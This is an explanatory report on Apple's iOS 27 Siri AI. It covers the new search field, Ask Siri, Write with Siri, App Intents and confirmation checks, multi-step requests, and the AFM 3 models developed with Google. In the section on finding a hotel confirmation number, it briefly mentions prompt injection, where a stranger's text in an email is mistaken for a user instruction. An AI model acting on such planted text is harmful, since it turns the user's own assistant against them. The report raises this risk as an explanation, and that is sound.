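People can still open apps and documents from the text field. To get an answer from Siri, they type a question and tap the blue arrow on the keyboard or "Show Results," according to Intriago's (2026) *Start Typing to Siri Right from Your Home Screen*, a guide to the July test version. When Bloomberg published its drawings of the interface in May, heise online asked in *iOS 27 Leaks and Renderings* whether every search on the phone would now go through an AI model. Intriago's steps suggest that people can find an app without asking Siri to write anything, but the steps don't show what software chooses the matches.

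Reviewers mostly liked being able to search from inside any app. The MacStories reviewer had complained for years that this was impossible on the iPhone, and he found that the field correctly detected whether he wanted to open an app or ask Siri something. Jain used it to look for other apps while watching YouTube and to do a sum while checking a bank balance. Within a week it was one of the features Jain used most.

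The field also gives better results than Spotlight for some searches. In Engadget's *iOS 27 preview*, the reviewer typed "Black Clover," an anime series, and Siri brought up the episode she had most recently been watching in the Crunchyroll app.

People can also ask Siri about the app they are using without leaving it. On a trip home to Rome, the MacStories reviewer disliked the mountain roads Apple Maps recommended. He swiped down over the map and asked, partly in Italian, for a route that used the motorway as much as possible. Siri suggested driving further south to join it at Cassino, which turned out to be a good choice, and built a route he could open in Maps.

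The main complaint is about ordinary web searches. Many people used Spotlight to type a few words and go straight to Google. The Executive Brief's *Apple’s new Siri wrecks Spotlight* summarizes one writer's account of doing this with the new field:

1. Type the words and tap "Show Results," taking care not to press Enter, which makes Siri write an answer.
2. Tap "Show More" beside the web links that Siri has chosen.
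3. Scroll down to "Search Google" and tap it.

This summary is secondhand and differs from Intriago's guide, in which "Show Results" also led to an answer from Siri. Apple may have changed the button between versions. But a MacRumors reader had a similar problem in June and went back to searching from Safari's address bar.

The merger seems to work well for people who want an answer or something stored on their phone, but badly for people who want a page of search results. It also makes the search field less predictable. Someone who types "Lisbon" might want their photos, the weather, a plane ticket in their email or a web search, and the old Spotlight at least made it quick to choose the web search.

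### Asking about a selected item

In Gurman's March examples of Ask Siri, a user could highlight text and ask for more information about it, or have Siri find related emails. He compared Ask Siri to an option in the ChatGPT iPhone app.

Apple did not use the name in its June announcement. It said that people could control-click on images, files or text to ask Siri about them, which described the feature on the iPad and Mac but did not make clear how it would work on the iPhone. According to Apple's user guide for iOS 27, an iPhone user touches and holds something on the screen, such as a file or photo, and chooses "Ask Siri" from the pop-up menu. MacRumors reports that this also works for selected text.

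Apple also lets people ask about a screenshot, which is useful when they can't select what they're interested in, such as part of a video.

| To do this | iPhone | iPad | Mac |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open "Search or Ask" | Swipe down from the Dynamic Island | Swipe down from the top center | Press Command and the space bar |
| Ask about one item | Touch and hold it, then choose Ask Siri | Control-click it | Control-click it |
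| Ask about part of the screen | Take a screenshot, then ask | Take a screenshot, then tap or circle the item | Use a keyboard shortcut, then select the area |

Gurman had reported Ask Siri only for Apple's built-in apps, but it may work in others too. Apple calls the menus "systemwide," and MacRumors says Siri works in any app, although its example is an image in Safari, Apple's own browser.

Suppose a tenant gets a long email from her landlord, and one paragraph sets out the terms for renewing her lease. Going by the guides from Apple, MacRumors and Intriago, she could use Siri on her iPhone roughly as follows:

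1. She selects the paragraph and chooses Ask Siri from the menu.
2. She types "When do I have to decide?" and Siri gives a short answer with the date.
3. She swipes down on the answer, and a text bar appears. She asks "What happens if I miss it?" without having to explain what "it" is.
4. She taps the arrows in the upper right corner, which open the conversation in the Siri app, where she can find it again next week.

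Instead of using the menu, she could swipe down with the email open and ask the same question, because Siri can use what is on the screen. This is quicker, but Siri is more likely to pick the wrong date if the email also gives dates for an inspection and a rent increase. Selecting the paragraph tells Siri which text she means.

### Write with Siri

Apple Intelligence had included Writing Tools since its first version. They could proofread, summarize or rewrite text in a different tone, but Gurman noted in March that they could be hard to find. He described a Write with Siri option at the top of the keyboard that would open the Writing Tools menu. In May, PhoneArena's *Your iPhone is getting a built-In AI grammar coach in iOS 27* relayed a report of a more advanced version with a "Help Me Write" option.

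Apple replaced the menu instead of adding a shortcut to it. 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 beta 2 includes Write with Siri* (2026) reports that the second test version of iOS 27 removed the old panel, which had buttons such as "Friendly" and "Professional." A large Write with Siri button appeared above the keyboard before the user typed anything, and shrank to a small Siri button beside the suggested words once they started. Tapping it opened a text field from the Dynamic Island, where the user described what they wanted. Gurman was right in March about the button's name and position, but Apple changed much more than he had reported.

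The tenant could use this to answer her landlord. She taps "Write with Siri" in her reply and types "Say I'd like to renew, but ask him to fix the heating first," and Siri writes the email. If it sounds too stiff, she can select the text, tap "Rewrite" and then "Edit with Siri," and describe the change she wants, according to Intriago's (2026) *Write Emails Using Siri AI*. She can also ask Siri to send it. In the version that 9to5Mac tried, when Siri edits existing text, the user can compare the edited text with the original and undo the change.

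A written request is more flexible than a row of buttons. The old panel could make an email friendlier, but it had no button for "mention the heating, and keep it under three sentences." Siri can also look up details in the user's data while it writes. But buttons show people what the software can do, and tapping "Professional" takes less effort than typing a request for that tone.

In Mail and Messages, Siri can also imitate how the user normally writes to each recipient, including tone and punctuation. In Apple's example, someone who usually sends their manager short bullet points gets a draft in the same format. This could fix a common problem with AI-written messages, which often sound nothing like the sender. But Siri needs earlier messages to imitate, and the tenant may have written to her landlord only twice. Apple's announcement does not explain what Siri does in that case.

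Siri now also proofreads automatically as people type, including in most third-party apps. This resembles the keyboard with grammar corrections that Gurman described on 31 March. The PhoneArena writer thought tools like these would save a lot of time, but worried that people who rely on them too much will get worse at writing.

Apple says people who have not turned on Siri AI still have the older Writing Tools. Two people with the same iPhone may therefore see quite different controls when editing an email.

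### Siri mode in the Camera app

The Siri mode that Apple announced in June is in the Camera app, alongside the photo and video modes. The user swipes to it at the bottom of the app, points the phone at something and taps the shutter button. On iPhones with a Camera Control, a button on the side of the phone, the user can hold that button down instead.

Siri can identify plants, animals and food, and estimate the calories in a meal, according to MacRumors' *iPhone Camera App Gets New Mode in iOS 27* (2026). It can also add an event to the calendar from a photo of a flyer. In the United States, it can split a restaurant bill between friends who use Apple Cash, Apple's payment service.

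Much of this was already possible with Visual Intelligence, an Apple feature that answers questions about what the camera sees. AppleInsider's *Visual Intelligence to be added to iOS 27 camera app* called the plan a slight rebranding of that feature. That is a little harsh, because the new mode puts the feature where people already go to take pictures and lets them continue the conversation in the Siri app.

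Apple began testing the same mode for the iPad's Camera app in November, in the second test version of iPadOS 27.3. In MacStories' *Posts tagged with "Siri AI"*, a writer found that it worked very well for recognizable products, and that he could circle an item with a finger or an Apple Pencil to search for it. But he said he often had trouble remembering to use Visual Intelligence.

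## How does Siri find personal data and act inside apps?

In March, Bloomberg reported that Siri would become a system-wide agent that used a person's messages, notes and emails. MacRumors (2026) pointed out shortly before WWDC that other chatbots had no access to the iPhone's Mail app, notes, photo library or messages. Apple was partly catching up, though, because Google's Gemini already drew on Google's own services for Android users.

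The Siri that Apple released can find things in this data and carry out actions in apps. In his MacStories review, *iOS and iPadOS 27*, Viticci (2026) thought Siri's underlying models were worse than competitors' models but considered this access an advantage no other company could match.

Siri relies on developers to supply searchable content and a list of actions, rather than looking at the screen and tapping buttons as a person would. The released version accepts only certain kinds of action. Apple began to remove that restriction in November, but so far only for developers.

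### The parts of the system

Siri's language models rely on other software to search the phone and send messages. A layer that Apple calls the system orchestrator connects the models to three other parts of the system.

| Part | What it holds | What it adds to a request |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlight semantic index | Searchable entries for emails, messages, photos and other content, including some from other companies' apps | The items most likely to contain the answer |
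| Onscreen context | Whatever is on the screen when the user makes the request | The meaning of words like "this" or "the second one" |
| App Toolbox | The actions available in the user's apps | An action Siri can run, such as sending a message |

Apple introduced these names to developers in its WWDC talk *Platforms State of the Union* (2026). 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI* quotes Federighi explaining to reporters how the parts fit together. Speech recognition first turns a spoken request into text. The orchestrator then builds a prompt, the text a language model receives, and sends it to a model on the device or in a data center, according to TechRadar's *This is how Apple built 'a Siri that’s profoundly more capable'* (2026). For questions about current events or general knowledge, Siri also consults an information service that Apple built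 itself.

Apple says the index and the Toolbox work entirely on the device, but personal data can still leave it. A model in a data center can read out a number from an email only if the phone sends it the relevant text, so privacy in those cases depends on how Apple's servers handle the data.

Rockwell told reporters in June that Apple's team had first built a version on top of the original Siri the year before. He said it worked but fell short of what they wanted, so they rebuilt Siri from the ground up. His comment does not settle the iPhone buyers' claim that Apple had no real working version in 2024.

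### Finding a hotel confirmation number

One of the examples in Apple's June announcement was finding a hotel confirmation number in an old email. Suppose a traveler asks, "What's the confirmation number for my hotel in Porto?" Going by the accounts of Federighi's talk, Siri would handle the question roughly like this:

1. Speech recognition turns the question into text.
2. The orchestrator builds a prompt, and a model interprets it. The traveler wants one number, and it is probably in a booking email.
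3. The orchestrator searches the Spotlight index. It gets back a few likely items, perhaps the hotel's email, a message to a friend about the trip and a receipt from an earlier stay.
4. The orchestrator passes the relevant text to a model along with the original question.
5. The model picks out the number and writes a short answer.

Apple may divide the work between its models differently, but Siri still has to do all of these things. Ahmed (2026), who tried the released version, reports in *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually* that Siri often tells the user where it is looking, such as in messages or emails.

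Other questions need more interpretation, such as "Who did I have lunch with two Tuesdays ago?", a sample request in MacRumors' guide. Siri has to work out the date, find a lunch on that day and identify the other person, who may appear only in a text message.

If the traveler has booked two hotels in Porto, the search may return both emails and the model may read out the wrong number. A model may also mistake text written by a stranger in an email for an instruction from the user. *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) describes this risk, known as prompt injection.

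### Searching by meaning

The search in step 3 is harder than it looks, because the email may not contain the words the traveler used. Suppose the inbox has these two emails:

- "Your stay at Casa do Rio is booked. Reference: KX4471."
- "Hotel deals in Porto! Book today for instant confirmation."

A keyword search for "hotel," "Porto" and "confirmation" finds the advertisement, which contains all three words, but misses the booking, which contains none. A semantic search compares meanings, so it can match the traveler's request to a booked stay with a reference.

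Apple's developer session *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas* (2026) gives a similar example. When someone asks for messages with a friend "about movies," Siri can find messages that mention film titles.

Semantic search systems usually use a neural network to turn each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In a toy example with two numbers per text, the traveler's question is (0.9, 0.1), the booking email is (0.8, 0.3) and the advertisement is (0.2, 0.9).

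Cosine similarity is a common way to compare two lists. It multiplies the numbers in matching positions, adds up the results, and divides by the product of the two lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the booking email, this gives (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3) ÷ (0.906 × 0.854), or about 0.97. The advertisement gets about 0.32, so the booking email ranks first.

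This method is less useful for finding exact matches. The string "KX4471" has no real meaning to compare, so an ordinary text search would work better. Last year's booking at the same hotel would also score about as well as this year's, so Siri would have to use the dates to choose between them.

Some content is also missing from the index. Apple tells developers not to rely on the index for collections that are very large, are stored on a server or change too often. The app can search these collections itself. In a sample music app that Apple (2026) showed developers, the index contains the user's playlists but not individual songs. When someone asks for a song, Siri passes a description of it to the app, which looks for a match. Siri can also open the app's own search results.

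If an app doesn't update its indexed entries when a user edits or deletes something, Siri may answer from the old version.

### Using what is on the screen

At the June session for reporters, TechRadar's writer saw Siri recognize that an image open on a Mac was a month's schedule of soccer games, which it could add to the calendar. Siri can also read visible text in apps whose developers haven't added support for it.

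But Apple told developers that this basic understanding is "limited to exactly what's in the pixels." If a music app shows a list of songs, Siri can read their titles but can't play them. It also may not be able to name the artist if the name isn't on the screen.

Developers can fix this by linking each item on the screen to the app's own record of it. When someone says "Play the third one," Siri gets a particular song, including details the screen doesn't show. In a list, the links can also cover items the user has selected and then scrolled out of view.

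The same approach works for things that are not on the screen. For example, a user can tell Siri to reply to a message announced through AirPods, or ask for the live version of the song that is playing.

### From an answer to an action

Apple used a sample origami app with a built-in chat to demonstrate a request that ends in an action. The presenter began with two questions that only required Siri to look things up. She asked who was coming to origami night, and Siri named four people based on their messages. She then asked what one of them, Richard, was bringing, and Siri said he was thinking of pizza.

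She then told Siri to text Richard, "Can you make one of the pizzas vegetarian?" Siri had to choose the action for sending a message from the Toolbox and fill in the recipient and the text. If she had known several Richards, Siri might have asked which one she meant.

Once Siri had everything it needed, it asked, "Ready to send it?" The presenter had to confirm, and the app sent the message only after she said yes.

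Siri asks for confirmation only in some cases. Apple's engineers said it may not ask when someone changes a private calendar event, but may ask if the event has other attendees, because the change would affect them too. It can also ask before canceling an event. Some actions require the user to unlock the device. Deleting a photo requires this by default, according to Apple's security session for developers.

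The system uses a "dynamic risk evaluation" to decide when to apply these checks, according to Apple's *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, a reply on its developer forum. Developers can also set some of the checks themselves. This is more convenient than confirming every small change, but users will find it harder to predict when Siri will ask for confirmation.

Developers also have some responsibility for safety. Siri treats an app's content as private unless the app marks it as public or shared. If a developer forgets to mark a shared calendar, Siri may change an event without asking, even though other people will see the change.

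### How developers describe their apps

Developers use a framework called App Intents to make their apps' content and actions available to Siri. They describe two kinds of thing:

- An entity is a piece of content, such as a message, a contact or a photo. Its description includes what it is, how to identify it, and important properties such as a title or date.
- An intent is an action, such as sending a message. Its description lists the information the action needs, and the developer connects it to the code that does the work.

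The developer of a messaging app would first describe its messages, contacts and conversations as entities, then match them to schemas, which are Apple's standard descriptions of common content and actions. Apple has trained its language models to recognize these schemas. To let Siri send messages, the developer would choose the standard "send message" action and connect its recipient and text to the app's existing code.

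Xcode, Apple's programming tool, checks for missing pieces. In Apple's demonstration, it failed to build an app that could send messages but had no action for drafting them, because Siri may need to show a draft before asking for confirmation.

Developers don't have to list the phrases people might use, because Apple's models interpret the wording. "Text Richard" and "Let Richard know" can lead to the same action. People can phrase a request almost however they like, which is a big improvement on the older Siri, but the schemas preserve some of the old limits. In the released version, the action still has to be one that Apple has defined.

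Sending something from one app to another takes a little more work. If a user says "Call this contact" in a messaging app, that app has to supply the contact in a standard form that the calling app can use. Developers can also report what people do by hand in their apps, so if someone always messages a particular friend in one app, Siri may learn to use that app for that friend.

Siri can do very little in an app whose developer has done none of this. The index has no content from the app, and the Toolbox has no actions for it. Siri may be able to explain text on the screen, but it can't book the table or cancel the order shown there.

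Some other AI agents avoid this problem by looking at screenshots and clicking buttons. This can work in almost any app, but it is often slow, and one wrong click can do something the user didn't want. In March, Gurman mentioned a later plan for Siri to move through an app's menus by voice, which could reduce its dependence on developers.

### Opening Siri to more apps

Apple groups its schemas into categories called domains, such as mail, photos and messages. Many developers found in June that their apps didn't fit any of these domains. In *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, a post on Apple's developer forum, zulfishah (2026) asked whether Siri would work with an app's own actions, such as adding a tag to a contact.

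Another developer in the thread pointed to a hiking app that Apple had published as sample code. None of Apple's domains covered hiking trails, so a user could not ask Siri to compare routes, and the developer could not change that.

According to the same thread, Apple's engineers said at a question-and-answer session that content could be discoverable without fitting a domain, but actions had to fit one to run. One developer suggested getting around this by putting a separate AI agent inside an app and having Siri send it messages, since messaging was an approved category, but he had not tried it.

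In July, testers using the third beta of iOS 27 first noticed Siri getting information from other companies' apps. Some electric car owners could ask Siri for their remaining battery charge, which it got from an app after requesting permission. Lovejoy (2026), in *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps*, reported that this worked with Ford's app and with Tessie, an independent app for Tesla owners, but apparently not with Tesla's own app. A colleague of Lovejoy's could not get it to work with his electric car.

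These examples are good evidence that the connection worked, but they involved only looking up a fact. Apple had said in June that personal context would extend to other companies' apps if their developers supported Spotlight, so testers may simply have found the first apps where it worked.

The larger change came on 3 November, with the first test versions of iOS 27.3 and Apple's related operating systems. Apple now lets developers connect any custom action to Siri, such as checking a delivery, booking a table or placing an order. Siri can also find any content that an app has put in the Spotlight index, "not just the ones that fit an existing schema," according to Apple's statement in *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers* (Tsai, 2026). That wording suggests the earlier limits applied to content as well as actions, although developers had reported hearing otherwise from Apple's engineers.

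Apple also introduced skills, which are written instructions that developers can include in an app to guide Siri through requests involving several actions. Users will not always have to name the app they want. For example, if a ride-hailing app is showing a trip's progress, Siri can connect "change the ride address" to that app.

In *Siri AI's Evolution Is Both Surprising and Obvious*, Viticci (2026) called this a major reversal for an update midway through the year's release cycle. The developers Tsai quoted were mostly delighted, and one had not expected the change before the next WWDC. Another wanted a way to offer some actions only to Siri, because an action that suits Siri may not suit Shortcuts, Apple's app for building automations.

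Each app is limited to about 40 actions, according to TWiT.tv's *Apple Unleashes Siri AI for All Apps* (2026), though this figure comes from an AI-generated summary of a podcast. The first test version also had a security bug. Apple warned that Siri could sometimes show an app's data while the device was locked, even when the developer had required unlocking, according to Antipov (2026), in *Apple открыла Siri AI всем разработчикам. Но простым пользователям придётся подождать*.

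### What works in December 2026

Most iPhone owners cannot use the November additions yet. Antipov reports that Apple plans to release them within a few months. Developers can test them internally now but cannot submit apps that use them to the App Store until spring 2027, as *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (Levytam, 2026) also reports.

| Apps | What Siri can do | Status |
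|---|---|---|
| Apple's own apps | Find emails, photos and notes; edit a message just sent; add a song to a playlist; save a recipe in Notes | Released |
| Other apps in Apple's original domains | Standard actions, such as sending a message, if the developer has added them | Released |
| Apple's own apps, with new actions | Find a coffee shop the user visited last week; archive files unopened for over a year | In testing |
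| Any other app | Custom actions, such as booking a table or checking a delivery | Developers only |

At least 15 of Apple's own apps are getting new actions, including Calendar, Files, Mail, Maps, Photos and Safari. In other companies' apps, what Siri can do depends largely on which actions the developer has added. Siri may be able to send messages in one messaging app but not in another that looks almost the same.

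Apple's management apparently wants Siri to do much more than this. Chawake (2026) reports in *Apple CEO reportedly wants an agentic Siri, and he wants it fast* that John Ternus, who succeeded Tim Cook as chief executive, is pressing engineers to move faster on AI, and that a more agentic Siri could arrive as early as 2027.

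## Can Siri carry out several commands in one request?

Siri AI can sometimes carry out several commands from one sentence, such as setting multiple timers. People who tried harder combinations on test versions of iOS 27 had mixed success, especially when one step needed the result of another. Apple's main demonstration of a multi-step task, planning a World Cup watch party, used a series of separate requests.

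### What was new in the 31 March report

Gurman gave the example of a single prompt combining a weather check, a calendar appointment and a message. He noted that Siri still required a separate request for each.

The older Siri could already add several items to a shopping list in one command. In *New Siri multitasking upgrade detailed in latest iOS 27 report*, Hall considered this about the limit of its abilities. People could also use the Shortcuts app to make one phrase trigger several actions, if they set this up in advance. Some retellings made the older Siri sound more limited than it was. heise's *Siri* described combining commands as "currently impossible," and MacRumors wrote that Siri could not parse queries with multiple components.

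From 2023, the older Siri could also take one command after another without people saying "Siri" each time, according to AppleInsider's *Improved Siri will understand multiple commands in a single sentence*. iOS 18 then improved its memory of the previous request. SlashGear's *15 Things You Should Never Ask Siri* gives the example of creating an event and then asking Siri to change the date. This didn't always work well, and heise thought Siri could only barely handle requests that referred back to earlier ones.

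The new feature was that users could combine different kinds of command in one sentence without preparing anything first. Apple was late to offer this. One MacRumors reader commented that Amazon's Echo speakers had accepted compound commands since 2019.

### Independent and dependent tasks

Some combinations are much harder than others, mainly because of how the tasks relate to each other.

| Request | Relationship between the tasks | If the first task fails |
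|---|---|---|
| "Start a timer for 15 minutes, then tell me the weather" | Independent | Siri can still do the second |
| "Get directions to the restaurant and send them to Alex" | The second needs the result of the first | Siri has nothing to send |
| "Check Saturday's forecast, and if it's dry, invite Alex for a hike" | The first decides whether the second should happen | Siri should not send the invitation |

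The three tasks in Gurman's example may or may not depend on each other. If the message has nothing to do with the appointment, Siri can do the tasks in any order. But if someone says "put a picnic in my calendar for Saturday and text Priya about it," Siri needs the details of the picnic before it can write the text.

### Why combined requests are hard

Siri first has to work out how many tasks a sentence contains, and it can't do this reliably by looking for the word "and". "Text Priya and Tom that I'm late" is one command with two recipients. "Remind me to call the dentist and buy stamps" could mean one reminder or two. Another MacRumors reader joked that if you asked the older Siri for a 30-minute timer and a reminder with five minutes left, it would set a timer for 35 minutes. The correct response is one alert after 25 minutes and another after 30, so Siri has to subtract as well as split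 the sentence.

Siri may also need to carry out the tasks in a different order from the one in the request. For "Tell Sam when I'll be home and get me directions," it has to find the route first to get the arrival time, then pass that time to the messaging app. The system orchestrator is responsible for coordinating these steps, but it can do so only if both apps offer the right actions through App Intents.

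People also often leave out information. If someone asks for an appointment with Dana but doesn't give a time, Siri can guess or ask. Too many questions would make the combined request slower than separate ones, but a wrong guess could affect every command after it.

Finally, Siri needs a way to handle a task that fails partway through a request. It could continue with the remaining tasks, stop, or try to undo what it has already done. Continuing is fine for a timer and a weather report, but it would be a bad idea if Siri failed to move a meeting and then texted everyone the new time. Sending messages last is usually safest, because they are harder to take back than a calendar entry.

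### Sending directions to a friend

MacRumors gave the example of getting directions and then sending them to someone. Suppose Maya is at work and says, "Get directions to the restaurant tonight and send them to Alex." Siri's exact method may differ, but it would have to do roughly the following:

1. It splits the request into two tasks. "Them" refers to the directions, so it has to get those before it can send anything.
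2. It looks for the restaurant, since Maya didn't name it. Her email contains a booking for tonight at Trattoria Lucia. If there were two bookings, Siri should ask which one she meant.
3. It gets a route from Maps. The route starts at Maya's office, but Alex is coming from somewhere else. Siri should probably send the restaurant's location, so that Alex can get his own directions.
4. It looks for Alex and finds two in her contacts, a colleague and a friend. The friend texted her about dinner this afternoon, so he is the more likely choice. If Siri is still unsure, it should ask.
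5. It drafts the message, shows Maya the text and the recipient, and asks whether to send it.
6. Maya says yes. Siri sends the message and tells her that it has done so.

Siri can sometimes resolve an unclear name from context. In a test described in *iOS 27 Review* (Moren, 2026), it correctly identified a pool party guest with an ambiguous name because the name appeared near that of the guest's partner.

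The confirmation in step 5 is useful, but it won't catch every mistake. Maya would probably notice if Siri had chosen her colleague, but she might not notice if it had found last month's booking at a different branch of the same restaurant. Siri would then carry out every later step correctly and still send Alex to the wrong place.

### How errors compound

Even a fairly reliable assistant will often fail at long tasks. If each step succeeded 95% of the time and failures were independent, a three-step request would be fully completed about 86% of the time (0.95³), and a ten-step request about 60% of the time.

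These figures are invented, but they show why small improvements at each step matter. Siri would need to get each step right about 98.3% of the time to complete the three-step request 95% of the time.

Failures are often not independent. If Siri mishears a name in a noisy room, every step that uses the name may fail. When failures cluster like this, more requests succeed completely than multiplying the steps' success rates would suggest, but the unsuccessful ones tend to fail at several steps.

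The effect of a failure also depends on whether the tasks are linked. If one of three independent tasks fails, the user still has two useful results, but when later tasks rely on earlier ones, an early failure can make the rest worthless.

People who make separate requests can correct Siri's mistakes along the way. For example, a user who first asks where she is eating tonight can fix a wrong answer before Siri uses it for anything else. A long conversation is therefore an easier test for Siri than one long command, even if the final result is the same.

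### The World Cup watch party

Justin Titi, a senior director who works on Siri, gave Apple's most elaborate demonstration at WWDC on 8 June. Sullivan's description makes it sound like one request, in which a presenter asked Siri to plan a watch party and Siri then found the schedule, looked through messages and prepared an invitation.

Titi actually gave Siri the task in pieces. The accounts in Cult of Mac's *I tested the new Siri AI against Apple’s claims* (2026) and by Low and Bell (2026), in *WWDC 2026*, give roughly this sequence:

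1. He asked about upcoming World Cup games.
2. He asked for dishes inspired by the two countries in one of the matches.
3. He asked about a dessert, and Siri found the details in his messages. Sullivan identifies it as coconut cookies.
4. He told Siri to "bring this together" into a menu.
5. He asked Siri to share the menu with his friends. Siri drafted a message and showed him buttons to send or edit it.

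Titi therefore did much of the difficult work himself by dividing the party into tasks and putting them in order, and he could check each answer before continuing. Siri still had to interpret "this" as the results of several earlier questions and include the menu in the message, which the older Siri could not have done. But the demonstration is not good evidence that someone could get the same result by saying "plan a watch party and invite my friends."

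Rockwell's demonstration earlier in the keynote was structured similarly. MacRumors' *Apple Announces 'Siri AI' at WWDC 2026* (2026) describes "chained, multi-step requests," in which he asked about a Suki Waterhouse concert, learned that tickets required a lottery, and told Siri to remind him when the lottery opened. He made each request separately.

Rockwell came closer to a compound command when he said, "Give me directions to the arch with a stop at Jeff's," according to the transcript in *Apple WWDC 2026 June 8* (2026). The arch was in a photo of the coast at Santa Cruz, and Jeff's address was in an old message. Siri had to turn both descriptions into places before it could make a route, but it had already found them because Rockwell had asked about each one moments earlier. He also asked for only one action, which was to give directions.

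### What happened in hands-on tests

MacRumors' *Hands-On With iOS 27's Siri AI* (2026), based on the first test version, reported that Siri could carry out multiple tasks in one request. In July the MacStories reviewer found that it often could, giving the example of setting several timers with one command. Timers are among the easiest cases because Siri repeats the same action with different durations, and no timer depends on another.

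Siri had more trouble when the MacStories reviewer asked for tasks from two sections of a list in the Reminders app. It found the sections but also included a task from a third.

He then tried a request in which the second action depended on the first. He asked Siri to get his latest screenshot and put a frame around it using a shortcut he had made. Siri picked an older screenshot and could not do the two actions in sequence, but told him so. When he asked it to copy the screenshot to the clipboard instead, Siri asked him to confirm and then said it couldn't.

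The framing test was fairly demanding because it relied on a custom shortcut, but copying an image is a basic operation. The second failure also suggests that Siri did not always check whether it could finish a task before asking for permission. That could leave a longer request only partly completed.

Siri did better when a request needed some interpretation but only one action. *The New Siri AI* reports that a blogger looking at a place in Maps could tell Siri to add it to the calendar for the weekend, and Siri filled in the details. Moren had Siri add a flight from a web page to his calendar. These requests save a lot of typing and may be more useful in daily life than asking for the weather and a timer together.

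But even a single command could take two turns. While driving, Moren asked Siri to play an old podcast episode about the American Revolution without knowing its title. Siri told him it had found the episode but didn't play it until he said, "Play that." He was still delighted, because he would never have tried this with the older Siri.

### Repeating Apple's demonstrations

In June, Cult of Mac's tester repeated the watch-party demonstration with a baseball game between Cleveland and Cincinnati. Siri suggested local dishes and correctly identified a dessert the tester had made for a party, a strawberry jello pretzel salad, but dated it to six years earlier instead of the previous month. It then put everything into a menu.

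Siri also offered to make a shopping list, but failed at this. The list included ground beef for chili but no beans, tomato sauce or onions, and it gave no quantities. Siri needed to choose a recipe for each dish before it could make a useful list, and it seems to have skipped that step.

When the same tester tried his own version of the concert demonstration, Siri got the first question wrong, missing a singer's upcoming festival date in Germany. He started again with a different singer, and the whole sequence worked, including the reminder. Siri also distinguished between two kinds of ticket presale.

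In Techlicious' *Is the new Siri really better*, the writer asked Siri to turn on a 7:30 alarm, then asked about other alarms around that time. Siri named two and turned them on too when asked. The older Siri would have needed the exact times again.

### Tasks that Siri has no actions for

Some multi-step requests fail because Siri cannot operate the app at all. Tom's Guide's *I spent a week with Siri AI* describes using one voice command on a Samsung phone to have Gemini order a coffee and a donut through the delivery app DoorDash. Gemini took more than two minutes but completed the order. Siri failed the same test in June.

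This is weak evidence about whether Siri can plan several steps, because Siri had no way to carry them out in DoorDash. *The New Siri AI* found Siri fairly reliable at choosing the right actions when they existed. When they didn't, Siri often gave instructions for doing the task by hand.

These accounts are anecdotes, mostly from unfinished software, and none reports how often compound requests succeed. *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (Snell, 2026) points to a broader set of 125 tests of the released version. Based on the summer evidence, it seems reasonable to combine simple, unrelated commands, but safer to request steps that depend on each other one at a time.

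Apple is still working on the harder multi-command requests. With the skills Apple introduced in November, a delivery company could, for example, tell Siri to check that a restaurant is open before filling a basket and to show the total before placing the order.

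## Which AI models run the new Siri, and what did Google contribute?

Siri AI uses five models that Apple calls the third generation of its Apple Foundation Models, or AFM 3. Apple developed them with Google and used the output of Google's Gemini models to train at least four of them. Two of the five models run on the user's device and three run on servers. Google doesn't offer any of them to its own customers.

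### What the companies confirmed about the deal

Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year for a model with 1.2 trillion parameters, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025). Parameters are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. A model with more of them can usually do more, but needs more memory and computing power. Apple's own cloud model had 150 billion at the time, an eighth as many.

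9to5Mac's *Apple nears $1 billion Google deal for custom Gemini model* cites Bloomberg's reporting that Google beat Anthropic to the contract mainly on price. Gemini would act as Siri's planner, which decides how to carry out a complex task, and its summarizer, which puts information together. Apple's own models would continue to handle some other features. Apple's managers reportedly did not want to depend on Gemini for long, and hoped to have their own 1-trillion-parameter model ready as early as 2026.

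Apple and Google confirmed the partnership on 12 January 2026 in a joint statement published by Google (2026). It described a multi-year collaboration in which the next Apple Foundation Models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology." The statement gave no price or model size, and Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) noted that the terms had not been disclosed.

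Three days later, MacRumors ran the headline *Apple's Google Gemini Deal Could Be Worth $5 Billion* (2026). That figure may be consistent with the earlier one, since $1 billion a year for five years would total $5 billion. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, declined to discuss the terms. In February, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, added only that Google was Apple's "preferred cloud provider," 9to5Mac reported.

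| Claim | What Apple and Google have said |
|---|---|
| The deal lasts several years and covers AI models and cloud technology | Both confirmed it in January 2026 |
| Apple pays about $1 billion a year | Neither has confirmed a price |
| Google supplies a 1.2-trillion-parameter model | Apple has not published the size of any AFM 3 server model |
| Gemini handles planning and summarizing, and Apple's own models do some of the rest | Apple says it developed all five models with Google |
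| Google's model runs on Apple's own servers | Apple's most capable model runs in Google's cloud |

The last two claims do not match the finished product very well. Apple may have changed its plans after November 2025, or Bloomberg's sources may have known about only part of the project. The 1.2-trillion-parameter model could be the basis of Apple's largest server model, or Apple could have tested it and never released it.

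### The five models

Apple described the models in a technical post on 8 June 2026.

| Model | Where it runs | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | Text and image understanding, with 3 billion parameters |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On Apple's most capable devices | Siri's expressive voices, more accurate dictation and other tasks, with 20 billion parameters |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple's own chips | Most server requests, with an emphasis on speed and cost |
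| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Servers with Apple's own chips | Making and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | NVIDIA chips in Google's cloud | Complex reasoning and tasks that involve using apps or other tools |

All three server models run on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for AI requests. Apple extended this system to Google's data centers for Cloud Pro and says the same privacy protections apply there.

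Siri may use several models for one request. On-device models produce Siri's voice and answer some requests, while the system orchestrator sends harder ones to a server. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, told reporters that the goal was to choose whichever model gave the best response with the shortest delay, according to 9to5Mac.

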